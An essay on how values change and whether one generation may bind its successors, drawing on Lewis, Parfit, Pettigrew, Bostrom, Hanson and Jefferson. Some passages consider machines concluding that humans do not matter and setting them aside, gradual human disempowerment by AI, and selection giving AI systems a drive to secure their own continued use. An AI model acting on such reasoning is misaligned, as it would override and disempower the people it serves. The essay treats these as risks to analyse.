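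The essay also warns that convergence might not favour us. Machines designed to be friendly to humans might learn enough about the universe to conclude that we do not matter, and reluctantly set us aside. A realist cannot rule this out. If humans really did not matter, a rule protecting humanity would rest on a mistake, although someone partial to humans might keep it anyway.

But taking a machine's word for this would be unwise. The conclusion would be more credible if minds that started with very different aims reached it independently and could explain it in steps that humans could at least partly check. Without evidence of this kind, we could not tell whether the machine had made a moral discovery or just had different tastes.

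Carlsmith has written against moral realism but is not certain that it is false. The main objection is that we seem to have no way of knowing moral facts, and he thinks similar objections arise for mathematics and consciousness. He therefore wants civilisation to remain able to recognise moral truth, if there is any. This is a good reason to avoid permanent limits, which would stay in force even after someone discovered they were wrong, but a much weaker reason to have no limits while nobody knows how to recognise such a discovery. Knowing the moral truth also would not entitle anyone to force it on others, just as Christians, in Carlsmith's example, do not have to endorse inquisitions.

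### What if the values of 1800 still bound us?

For most of history, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to free men. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher cites the collapse of this view over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a clear case of moral change, and adds that nothing guarantees that today's morality is correct.

Suppose the governments of 1800 had been able to fix their values permanently. At the time, Britain allowed slavery in its colonies and let its merchants ship captives across the Atlantic. Women could vote almost nowhere, and in England a man could be hanged for having sex with another man. All of this would still be law. Many members of those governments were as sure of their values as we are of ours, but few people now would say they had a right to impose those values on us.

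We can roughly estimate how likely we are to be making serious moral mistakes too. Suppose that each of the last ten generations held at least one view that we consider a grave moral error. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next case will be the same after *n* cases without an exception is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which for ten generations is 11/12, or about 92%. The real evidence is weaker because generations inherit their errors, so ten that tolerated slavery are not ten independent cases. Even so, it would be very surprising if ours were the first generation without a grave moral error.

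A sceptic might reply that we call these changes progress only because they led to our own values. Even if values had drifted at random, people would still find their ancestors' values stranger the further back they looked, and might conclude that history had been improving. People in a world where slavery had spread might see its spread as progress too, so the impression of progress is poor evidence that progress has occurred.

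But the sceptic's reply does not help anyone who wants to bind later generations. If our values are no better than those of 1800, it is hard to see why we have the right to fix ours when the governments of 1800 had no right to fix theirs. If every generation has that right, the first one with the power to fix its values would have done so, and we would be living under its rules. If the changes since 1800 were improvements, there may be more to come, and fixing our values would prevent them.

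Our criticism also depends less on hindsight than the reply implies. Enslaved people objected to slavery without modern values, and by 1800 those in what is now Haiti had won their freedom by revolt. Defenders of slavery often claimed, falsely, that Africans were naturally less intelligent, and many of these defenders made money from slavery. A critic in 1800 could have pointed all this out using only the standards of the time. We can examine our own practices in the same way, such as how we treat farm animals. The animals cannot object in words, and the people who defend this treatment often profit from it or enjoy the food.

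We cannot tell from the history of moral error which of our own values are mistaken, so that history cannot show that caring about human survival is a mistake. Later generations can also go wrong. A German in 1925 who decided to adopt the prevailing values of 1935 would have been deferring to the Nazis. Past moral errors are therefore a reason to let later people correct us, but not a reason to assume that every change they make will be a correction.

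Some values of 1800 would have been much safer to make permanent than others. Abolitionists appealed to the command to love your neighbour, which many slaveholders also professed to follow. Making that command permanent, and leaving people to argue about what it required, would have done far less harm than making the laws on slavery permanent.

### Lewis on ruling one's successors

In *The Abolition of Man*, the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1943; full text at Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015) argued that legitimate moral reform always appeals to something its opponents already accept. He used the Chinese word *Tao* for the morality he believed the great civilisations shared. A reformer working within the *Tao* shows that one precept conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. Lewis compared such a reformer to a great poet who changes a language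 in keeping with its spirit. He argued that someone who rejects the whole tradition has no values left with which to criticise it.

Lewis's argument challenges anyone who wants to make human survival the one fixed limit and let every other value go. He said that people who reject traditional morality often fall back on preserving humanity as if that were a new foundation, when it is an old value from the same tradition. Facts about what would preserve humanity cannot establish that we ought to preserve it. If our duty to our parents is a superstition, he argued, so is our duty to posterity. That goes too far, since a person can have good reasons for keeping one inherited value and dropping another, though she does need to give them.

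Lewis's best-known argument is about the power of one generation over later ones. In his picture, each generation influences the next and resists the influence of the last. Suppose that people in one age, perhaps the thirtieth century, learn to make their descendants whatever they please through selective breeding and scientific education. Everyone born later would then be subject to them. Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but earlier people would already have settled how they would use them. Since only a few people in the ruling age would make the decisions, the conquest of human nature would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

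Lewis allowed that parents and teachers had always shaped the young, but he thought they had passed on a morality that bound them too, as old birds teach young birds to fly. The new rulers, whom he called the Conditioners, would decide what later people's consciences told them but would not be bound by morality themselves. They would treat people as a poultry-keeper treats chicks, preparing them for purposes the birds know nothing about. The puzzle about making the defendant the judge comes from Lewis. He concluded that the Conditioners would have only impulse to guide them, so heredity, digestion and the weather would rule humanity through them. He thought only a belief in objective value could prevent this.

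Carlsmith's answer to the puzzle also applies here. People can know where their kindness came from and be able to remove it, yet still act kindly. Lewis is right that teachers should follow the rules they teach, but they don't have to believe those rules are objectively true. A mother who believes that morality depends on human attitudes can still refuse to lie to her son.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone who shapes later people must be their master. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it to a different button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to be alive. Choosing Bob overrides nobody's existing wishes, unlike breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain, and Bob is as free as anyone else. If you give him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, you may know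 in advance that he will choose joy, but he still makes the choice himself. Similarly, if you learned that a powerful being had created you because your goals suited its plans, you would be just as able to quit your job as you are today.

This is persuasive about Bob, but another of Carlsmith's examples suggests that it leaves something out. A dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. He has not brainwashed them, because they never had other values, and the copies freely do what they want. This still looks like tyranny, and part of what is wrong is that he has excluded everyone who might have disagreed with him. So Lewis was right to worry about a few people deciding the values of everyone who comes later, even if he was wrong to think that this must make each later person a slave.

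Carlsmith notes that people who train AI systems cannot always claim to be creating a new mind, because training adjusts the same system repeatedly. If the system matters morally and already has aims it does not want to lose, further training may be more like rewiring an existing person.

If a generation tried to avoid ruling its successors by leaving their values alone, something else would shape those values. Carlsmith names undirected forces, such as chance and natural selection, and other people who are still trying to influence the future. If ten governments know how to design their successors and nine hold back, the tenth will do it alone. The ten could agree to hold back together, but whoever enforced the agreement would also be shaping the future. Parents face the same difficulty. A very young child has no settled values for them to respect, and if they never teach him to share, his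 temperament, friends and advertisers will shape his values instead.

Holding back from shaping later minds can still be worthwhile. Leaving their values to natural selection does not subject them to a dictator who plans to fill the world with loyal copies. But natural selection has produced parasitic wasps as well as kindness, so there is little reason to trust it to produce good values. A generation that holds back is still making a choice with partly foreseeable results, and can decide how far to shape its successors and by what means.

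### When the change alters the judge

In *The Invention of Man*, a reply to Lewis, Jordan (2008) asks what principles should guide people who modify their own minds. Ordinary decision theory gives little help because it bases choices on people's beliefs and values, and choosing to modify their minds will change their values.

Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) gives a famous example involving a single life. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." Years later he has lost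 them, and he asks her to consent.

Normally, a person can release us from a promise we made to him if he is thinking clearly, as the middle-aged man is. But Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that she had made her promise to someone else. In his view, a person survives over time much as a nation does, through connections that can be strong or weak. If a man's character and convictions change enough, we can describe his life as a series of selves. The young man she made the promise to is gone, and his later self cannot release her on his behalf.

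The same reasoning can count against the young man. Parfit compares successive selves with successive generations, and notes that most of us do not think children are bound by their parents' commitments. If the older man is like a descendant, it is unclear why the younger man may dispose of the older man's property. Having less in common makes it harder for the older man to cancel the promise, but it also weakens the right the younger man had to make decisions for him.

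Our sympathy for the young man may also depend on his ideals. Suppose he had been a harsh landlord who made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he later became generous. Most people would want her to break the promise. If so, values have no special authority just because they came earlier, whether they belong to a young man or to a generation.

The philosopher L. A. Paul adds a problem about knowledge in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks readers to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. You cannot judge it by your present preferences, because you do not know what you would be accepting or refusing. You also cannot simply trust the vampires, because becoming vampires changed what they like. Uploading raises the same problem, but a whole society may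 have to make the choice.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later raised a related problem about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any options. By one test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steered think so afterwards. But as Pettigrew explains, they may approve only because the nudge led them into an experience that changed their values.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

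Pettigrew came to the subject through years of wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change how much he valued time with his friends. He suggests that a person facing such a choice should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values and give each of them a say.

In Pettigrew's model, the value of an outcome is a weighted average:

*U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ*

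Each *Uᵢ* is the value that a past, present or future self gives to the outcome. Each *α* is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. She bases the probabilities only on her present beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true, so her other selves cannot complain if she uses the best evidence she has, though they could if she considered only her present values.

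In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and working in conservation. She now values independence too much to enjoy police work, but the job would probably make her value conformity more. Suppose she rates police work 3 by her present values and would rate it 8 after joining, while her rating of conservation would be 7 by either set of values. If her present and future selves get equal weight, police work scores 5.5 and conservation wins. Police work wins only if her future self gets more than 80% of the weight.

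Past selves can have a claim too. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He thinks Roshni may give that wish some weight after her grandmother's death. He also defends an obligation: people who have justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice must give some weight to the wishes of those who made them. By analogy, later minds might owe something to present people who made sacrifices for them. But Pettigrew says we benefit the dead by fulfilling wishes it was permissible for them to have, so a slaveholder's wish for slavery to continue would not count.

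Extending the model to generations is simple in principle. Suppose that present people rate a transition at −5, compared with 0 for carrying on as before, and that the successors it would produce rate it at +10. If present people have weight *w* and the successors have the rest, the total is

*−5w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 15w*

The transition's score is negative only if *w* is greater than two-thirds. With equal weights the score is +2.5 and the transition goes ahead, even though everyone alive at the start opposes it. In general, if present people rate the change at −*a* and successors rate it at +*b*, present people can block it only if their weight is above *b*/(*a* + *b*).

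| Present people's rating | Successors' rating | Weight above which present people can block the change |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +10 | 67% |
| −20 | +10 | 33% |
| −5 | +2 | 29% |
| −5 | +100 | 95% |

The model does not set the weights. If each individual counts equally, and there are 8 billion people now and 80 billion successors, present people get about 9% of the weight. They could then block a change that the successors rate at +10 only by rating it below −100. But there is also a case for giving present people much more weight. They will exist whatever happens and will lose something if the transition goes ahead. If it does not, the successors will never exist, so nobody will feel the loss of the +10. Whether that matters depends on whether not being created can count as a loss, which philosophers also dispute in debates about extinction.

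The figures are hard to compare as well. If a mind reports +100 where we would report +10, it might feel everything ten times as strongly as we do, or it might just use bigger numbers. Pettigrew argues that we can compare the values of one person's different selves, but comparing those of humans and machines would be harder because they share neither a body nor a history.

Agreement can also mislead when the parties expect different things. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both rate staying at home 0. Maura would rate a film about the president 3 and a political drama −5, and Noni would do the reverse. Each is 75% sure that it is the kind of film she likes, so each expects a value of 1 and wants to go. But whichever film it is, their ratings average −1, which is worse than staying at home. Similarly, humans might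 welcome a transition because they expect the machines to look after them, while the machines welcome it because they expect the humans to leave. To avoid this, Pettigrew would describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about, which is difficult when some of them belong to minds nobody has yet designed.

### Approval made to order

If the successors' ratings count at face value, anyone who wants a transition can get it by designing successors who love it. Present people would need just over two-thirds of the weight to block a transition that successors rate at +10. If the designers raise that rating to +1,000 without improving the transition itself, present people would need more than 99.5%. The same problem arises with the grandchildren who were fond of plastic trees.

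Pettigrew's example of Deborah suggests a problem with relying on later approval. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not prefer any other. Her later gladness would be real and easy to predict, but it is a poor reason not to wait, because she would presumably love a child conceived later just as much.

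Successors' approval of a transition is useful evidence that it is good only if they would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose we think a transition is as likely to be good as bad. If successors who can judge freely would approve of 90% of good transitions and 30% of bad ones, their approval raises the chance that this one is good from 50% to 75%. If their designers have made sure that they will approve of either kind, the chance stays at 50%.

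The dictator's loyal copies enjoy their lives, and anyone who cares about well-being should count that in favour of the world they live in. But their happiness should not also count as support for the dictator.

All attitudes have outside causes, so it would be a mistake to ignore every attitude that has them. Evolution made most of us glad to be alive, and our parents taught us much of what we care about. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that our preferences can change because of outside forces, from within, or for no particular reason, and that philosophers have hardly considered what this means for autonomy.

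Carlsmith suggests that it matters whether people agreed to the influence, understood it and could have walked away. The method matters too. He would be happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his brain. Minds that do not yet exist cannot agree to anything, so for them it may matter more whether their makers left them able to question the values they were given, and whether they will ever meet anyone who disagrees.

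How much we discount engineered approval can matter as much as the weights. If we count only a fifth of the successors' +10, it becomes +2, and present people can block the change with 29% of the weight instead of 67%. If we count none of it, present people's objection prevails if they have any weight at all.

Present people's ratings need the same scrutiny. Their −5 might come from a propaganda campaign, or from a dislike of anything unfamiliar that would fade within a month. Both sides' ratings would mean more if they came from people who had heard the opposing case and were free to change their minds. Idealised values appeal partly for this reason.

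In the mind-copying story, how much weight the uploaded minds' view deserves depends heavily on why they stopped caring about biological humans. If the engineers removed that concern to make copying popular, the minds' contentment is no reason to think the loss was acceptable. If the minds kept the concern at first and gave it up only after centuries of argument with others who still had it, their view deserves much more weight, even though the people at the start would have been horrified by it.

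## How values change when nobody chooses the change

Suppose the people at the start of the mind-copying story forbid nothing, and no engineer alters what the copies care about. Some copies like to visit their human relatives and save up to raise a child. Others would rather work. The hard workers earn more and can afford to run more copies of themselves, so the share of minds with no interest in biological humans grows slightly every decade. Eventually, hardly any minds are interested in them. Nobody argued or voted for this result, and most people at the start would have been appalled by it.

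When nothing is forbidden, competition, imitation, new technology and the changing needs of institutions can shape what people care about without anyone intending it.

### Selection without persuasion

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. It applies to running speed in deer and to religious devotion in people:

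ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

Here z is how strongly one individual has the trait, Z is the population's average, and ΔZ is the change in that average from one period to the next. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of its successors, meaning the members of the next period's population who come from it, including the individual itself if still alive. W is average fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, negative if they tend to have lower fitness, and zero if there is no such tendency. Δz is the average difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and E is the average over all individuals. The second part of the equation, which biologists call transmission bias, measures how far successors differ from their originals, giving more weight to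 individuals with many successors.

Suppose a devout group makes up 1% of a population and grows by 1% a year while everyone else's numbers stay the same. If members score 1 and everyone else scores 0, Z is the group's share of the population. If all the members' children stay devout, transmission bias is zero. In the first year the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.000099, and the group's share rises from 1% to about 1.01%, which is too small a change to notice. When the group reaches half the population, its share is growing by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. After 500 years the group is 145 times its original size and makes up about 59% of the population, even though nobody has converted.

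The result depends heavily on whether people stay in the group. If 0.5% of members leave each year and join the majority, the group's share after 500 years is about 10%. But some real groups grow much faster than 1% a year. Hanson writes in *Our Big Oops* that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group that starts at 1% of the population would outnumber everyone else in about 133 years if the number of other people stayed constant.

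Small families became normal in Italy. This could hardly have happened if children learned only from their parents, because couples with few children would have had few people to copy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's explanation that women picked up the practice from friends and from other women of their mothers' generation. In Price's terms, selection favoured large families but transmission bias outweighed it. Culture also makes selection and transmission bias harder to separate, because someone who takes an idea from a hundred people has no obvious cultural parent.

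### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what selection might do to minds that can copy themselves. He argues against the belief that because evolution produced consciousness and reason, it will go on producing good things. Only planets where evolution went well have anyone to observe its record, so we would see a record of success even if life had failed on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Progress could also stop in the future, even if past progress was not an accident.

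He calls his first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers.

1. Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves.
2. Scientists learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
3. Parts that fit a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standard parts spread.
4. Uploads start to hire other modules for things they used to do themselves. They begin with arithmetic, go on to language, and end with decisions about their own lives.
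5. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking become like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others displace them.

The result might be a society of structures more intelligent and complex than anything alive today, none of them conscious. This is the unconscious machine economy of the fourth test future. Bostrom would not object to minds made of silicon, as long as they were conscious. He admits that the most efficient package of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, in which case this scenario would not happen, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

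In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People today enjoy jokes, love, games, art and sport for their own sake. If those pleasures stopped helping anyone compete, selection would favour minds that did nothing but repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) helps explain why evolution would remove pleasures it created. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Animals have evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, inner tests that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that is likely poisonous before the poison can kill it. If our values began as stand-ins for what helped our ancestors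 survive and reproduce, we should not expect selection to preserve them once they stop helping.

Bostrom points out that human preferences are already poorly suited to maximizing descendants in our present circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Populations have grown more slowly than economies partly because people want few children and partly because children take years to grow up. Uploads would have no childhood, and those most eager to copy themselves would soon be the majority. Their numbers might double in days, which no economy could match, so average income would fall until minds could barely afford to run and had little left to spend on anything that did not earn money.

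Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt the hope that play would survive as a way of showing off. Peacocks do grow extravagant tails because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and poetry may advertise a quick mind. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today trust bank statements more than expensive watches. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which rival chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth.

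A way of life can also become marginal without dying out. If a community starts with half the world's wealth, and the other half grows 1% a year faster, the community will hold about 0.7% of the total after 500 years, even if it never gets poorer. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the competitors will have used resources that could have supported good lives. His argument is convincing if the competitors are mindless, but less so if they just work more than we would like.

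### Whether only a single world power could prevent this

Bostrom argues that if we are heading for these scenarios by default, only a singleton could prevent them. He first considers stopping the ruthless competitors from arising. Uploads could check their copies for errors, but minds also change by learning and by combining their parts in new ways. Some people alive today would make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Preventing all this might require banning all experimentation.

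Alternatively, a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that are conscious and enjoy themselves. The tax would make the country's economy less productive, so countries without it would grow faster. Selection would then act between countries instead of between minds. A singleton could keep the policy going because it has no rivals. Bostrom doubts that a free market alone would protect such minds. Stronger competitors might rob them, their own descendants might not share their values, and people who wanted them to survive might each wait for somebody else to pay.

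Bostrom himself raises the obvious objection to a singleton, that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. A singleton would also have to keep its own values from drifting. Bostrom doubts that individuals could reliably pass on their love of life over millions of years, and the same doubt applies to a singleton's officials, or to whatever machine replaced them. If one country among many goes wrong, its people can see something better in neighbouring countries, but a singleton's people would have no other country to look to.

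Bostrom might reply that a singleton need not be a world government, since his definition also covers a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. This makes the conclusion less alarming but also less informative, because a well-enforced treaty might qualify. If a treaty that covered only the copying of minds were enough, countries could remain independent in everything else. But the treaty would have to survive every later attempt to overturn it, and it is unclear whether such a limited one could.

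The argument is also conditional, since Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is the default. It would be rash to build something so dangerous now to prevent a problem that may never arise. But if uploads can double in days, governments that wait for clear evidence may have little time to act. A safer precaution would be to agree in advance on limits to copying that would take effect once copying became possible.

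### Hanson on cultures that no longer die

Hanson has almost the opposite worry, that culture now faces too little selection. In his view, humanity owes its success to people copying one another's behaviour while harmful ways of life died out. This works only if there are enough different cultures, under enough selection pressure, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and their own norms. *Our Big Oops* compares the situation three hundred years ago with today's.

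| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, dominated by one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The economy doubles in less than twenty years |
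| Change from within | Peasants resisted change | People admire activists who push for big changes |

Hanson thinks drift harms norms that people can hardly change alone, such as what a society expects of parents. He does not think it harms technology or business, because a firm can try a new method on its own and others can copy it if it works. His best evidence is falling fertility. He also blames drift for increasing mental illness, excessive regulation and much else, but those trends have many other possible causes. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Within a few centuries, he expects small, fertile religious groups to inherit the world, become rich and peaceful, and start to drift too.

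*Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds a reason why some values may be especially unstable. People often learn an abstract value such as fairness by watching what others do and guessing at the principle, and each person guesses slightly differently. These errors might cancel out if they were independent, but many people in a culture learn from the same few films, songs and famous events.

Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it is good at lasting and spreading, but such a culture need not be good in any other way. Bostrom's joyless workers would be extremely adaptive. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in farming societies that faced plenty of war and famine, so selection evidently does not remove cruelty. Hanson replies that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to want a culture adaptive enough to survive, but not one as adaptive as possible. Hanson accepts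 that remedies such as reviving war, poverty and disease would do severe harm.

Hanson also uses "drift" loosely, since he counts most of what activists have achieved as drift, whether or not they gave people good reasons to change their minds.

### Four decades of survey answers

In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that countries' values had grown further apart, although we might expect them to grow more alike if one elite culture dominates the world. They used the World Values Survey, which has questioned samples of adults in many countries since 1981. Their data covered 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice, and the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely those averages spread in each round. They also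 measured how far each country was from the global median.

The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and by 141% for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% when the survey first reached the country to 18% in the most recent figures, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region became more similar. The trend may be fading, since values in a fixed set of 33 countries were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

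In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls these results mildly good news because they show more variety than he feared. But he suspects that elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow them eventually. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that more educated people around the world tend to hold values closer to Western ones, which gives some support to the first suspicion. By contrast, *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* describes Thomas Talhelm's argument that growing wealth lets people express their own culture's values more fully, which would make cultures diverge. Talhelm used the same survey, so his finding of divergence is not independent confirmation.

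### Values that arrive with new technology

Technology can change values even where no culture is competing with another. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways this happens. Technology gives people new options and makes some decisions easier or harder. It makes new relationships possible, changes what people in a relationship expect of each other, and shifts the balance of power between them. It also changes how people see a situation, by giving them new information or new metaphors. The paper is about what people believe to be right and good, and leaves open whether moral truth itself ever changes.

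Danaher and Sætra's best example is the mechanical ventilator. It allowed doctors to keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved the organs. Doctors then had to decide whether it was acceptable to keep a patient on a ventilator for that purpose. Most ethicists concluded that it was, preferably with prior consent, and people came to accept a new definition of death, based on the brain. The ventilator's inventors had not set out to change that definition. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the concept of brain death also contributed to this change, because the machine's moral implications became clear only as people developed a way to describe such patients.

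Small conveniences can create duties too. When telephones were attached to walls, being out was an excuse for not answering. Now that people carry mobile phones, they have to explain why they didn't answer, even though nobody decided that we should owe each other constant availability.

Danaher has also sketched a model for the coming decades, which he describes as informed speculation. Societies solve problems with the intelligence of individuals, groups, or machines, and he suggests that each kind encourages values that protect it. For instance, a society that depends on clever individuals will treat individuals as what matters most morally. If the model is right, respect for individuals could weaken as machines take over more of the thinking, even if nobody argues that it should.

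### Institutions that no longer need people

Human values might also stay as they are and lose their influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these institutions cannot work without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Firms need customers, who have money mainly because firms also need workers. Labour has received about 60% of American national output for over a century. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

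Now suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that does not. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms turn to other customers. The state taxes AI companies instead of workers, so it has little to fear from citizens who refuse to work, pay taxes or serve in the military. Citizens may still vote, but they have little to bargain with if the government ignores the result. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. All of this can happen without machines rebelling or anyone deciding to hand over power.

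In the milder version, people might remain comfortable while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. In the worse version, machines outbid humans for land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and resist. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that society will slide into disempowerment without resistance. But many forms of resistance work because somebody needs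 the people resisting. If machines have already replaced the workers, a strike costs their employer nothing. Resistance therefore seems much more likely to succeed early, before people have lost their bargaining power.

States that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work, and some of them pay little attention to what their citizens want. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them, although Norway still needs its citizens to run the country.

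Heylighen doubts that language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have aims of their own. They produce text for people, take their goals from users' requests, and do not have to keep themselves alive. He concludes that they have no drive to survive or dominate, and that they absorb human values from the writing they learn from. His argument seems to fit a chatbot answering questions better than a system that works towards a goal for days. Gradual disempowerment could also happen with perfectly obedient machines, because the pressure comes from competition between the firms and states that use them. And if companies kept copying the machines that did most to secure their own continued use, selection might give machines the kind of drive that Heylighen says it gave living things.

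### Telling drift from learning

Learning here means a change in values that happens because people have come across relevant facts, arguments or experiences. Drift involves no such reasons, though it can also look like progress, as the comparison with 1800 showed. In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson points out that a change in values typically ends a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be glad they won. He asks how far we can trust those stories.

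The Price equation suggests checking whether anyone changed their mind. In the example of the hard-working copies, every mind keeps the values it started with, so the whole change comes from selection and nobody has learned anything. Records of how many copies each mind made would show this, whatever the survivors believed about their own wisdom.

The same check gives a different result for Canada. In Jackson and Medvedev's data, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 about two decades later. Suppose that by then 40% of Canadian adults had come of age or immigrated since 2000, and that the average among the rest was still 0.49. To bring the overall average to 0.74, the newcomers would have needed to average about 1.1, above the scale's maximum. Deaths among less tolerant older people would account for part of the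 gap, but many Canadians must have changed their minds.

That rules out selection as the whole explanation, but people can change their minds because of fashion as well as for good reasons. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether they would have changed in the same way if the facts had been different. Canadians probably became more tolerant partly because they got to know gay couples and saw that the usual fears were unfounded. That would count as learning, since frightening experiences would have had the opposite effect. They probably also drifted, following celebrities who could as easily have taken the other side.

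A material cause also doesn't settle whether people learned something when their values changed. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that the legal abolition of slavery followed the start of the industrial revolution, because machines removed some of the need for slave labour. But the arguments against slavery were already good, and machines may have made it easier to listen to them. In that case, a change in technology allowed people to learn.

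If people reached the same values independently, that would be better evidence of learning, just as independent agreement would make a machine's moral conclusions more credible. The growing gap in values between Western countries and the rest is some evidence against the idea that everyone is steadily discovering the same moral truths. The evidence is weak because forty years is a short time and people in different countries hear very different arguments.

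Finally, people can find out what caused a belief and see whether they still hold it. The new definition of death is open to suspicion because it was convenient for surgeons who needed organs. But van de Poel includes brain death among the historical cases in which a new technology made people uncertain about a moral question and led them to investigate it. Doctors and ethicists could ask whether they would still count brain death as death if nobody had ever transplanted an organ. Anyone who answers yes has a reason for the view that does not depend on its convenience.

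## How values could be frozen, and what that would cost

People who fear that values will drift could try to lock in today's. Lawmakers have long tried something similar by writing laws and constitutions meant to bind future generations. But the people who enforce those laws die, and their successors may have different views. Machines that could enforce values indefinitely might remove that obstacle, but mistaken values could then last as long as sound ones.

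### When laws should lapse

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789, Jefferson denied that one generation has any right to bind the next. He argued from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that living people may use it and take what it produces but do not own it. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlasted him, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought a society has no rights beyond those of its members, so it has no right to leave such debts either.

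To work out how long a society can bind itself, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on commitments for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real people come of age and die every day, so he looked for when most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. Using a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half of the people over 21 on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he argued, every debt, law and constitution expires, and enforcing it is "an act of force, and not of right".

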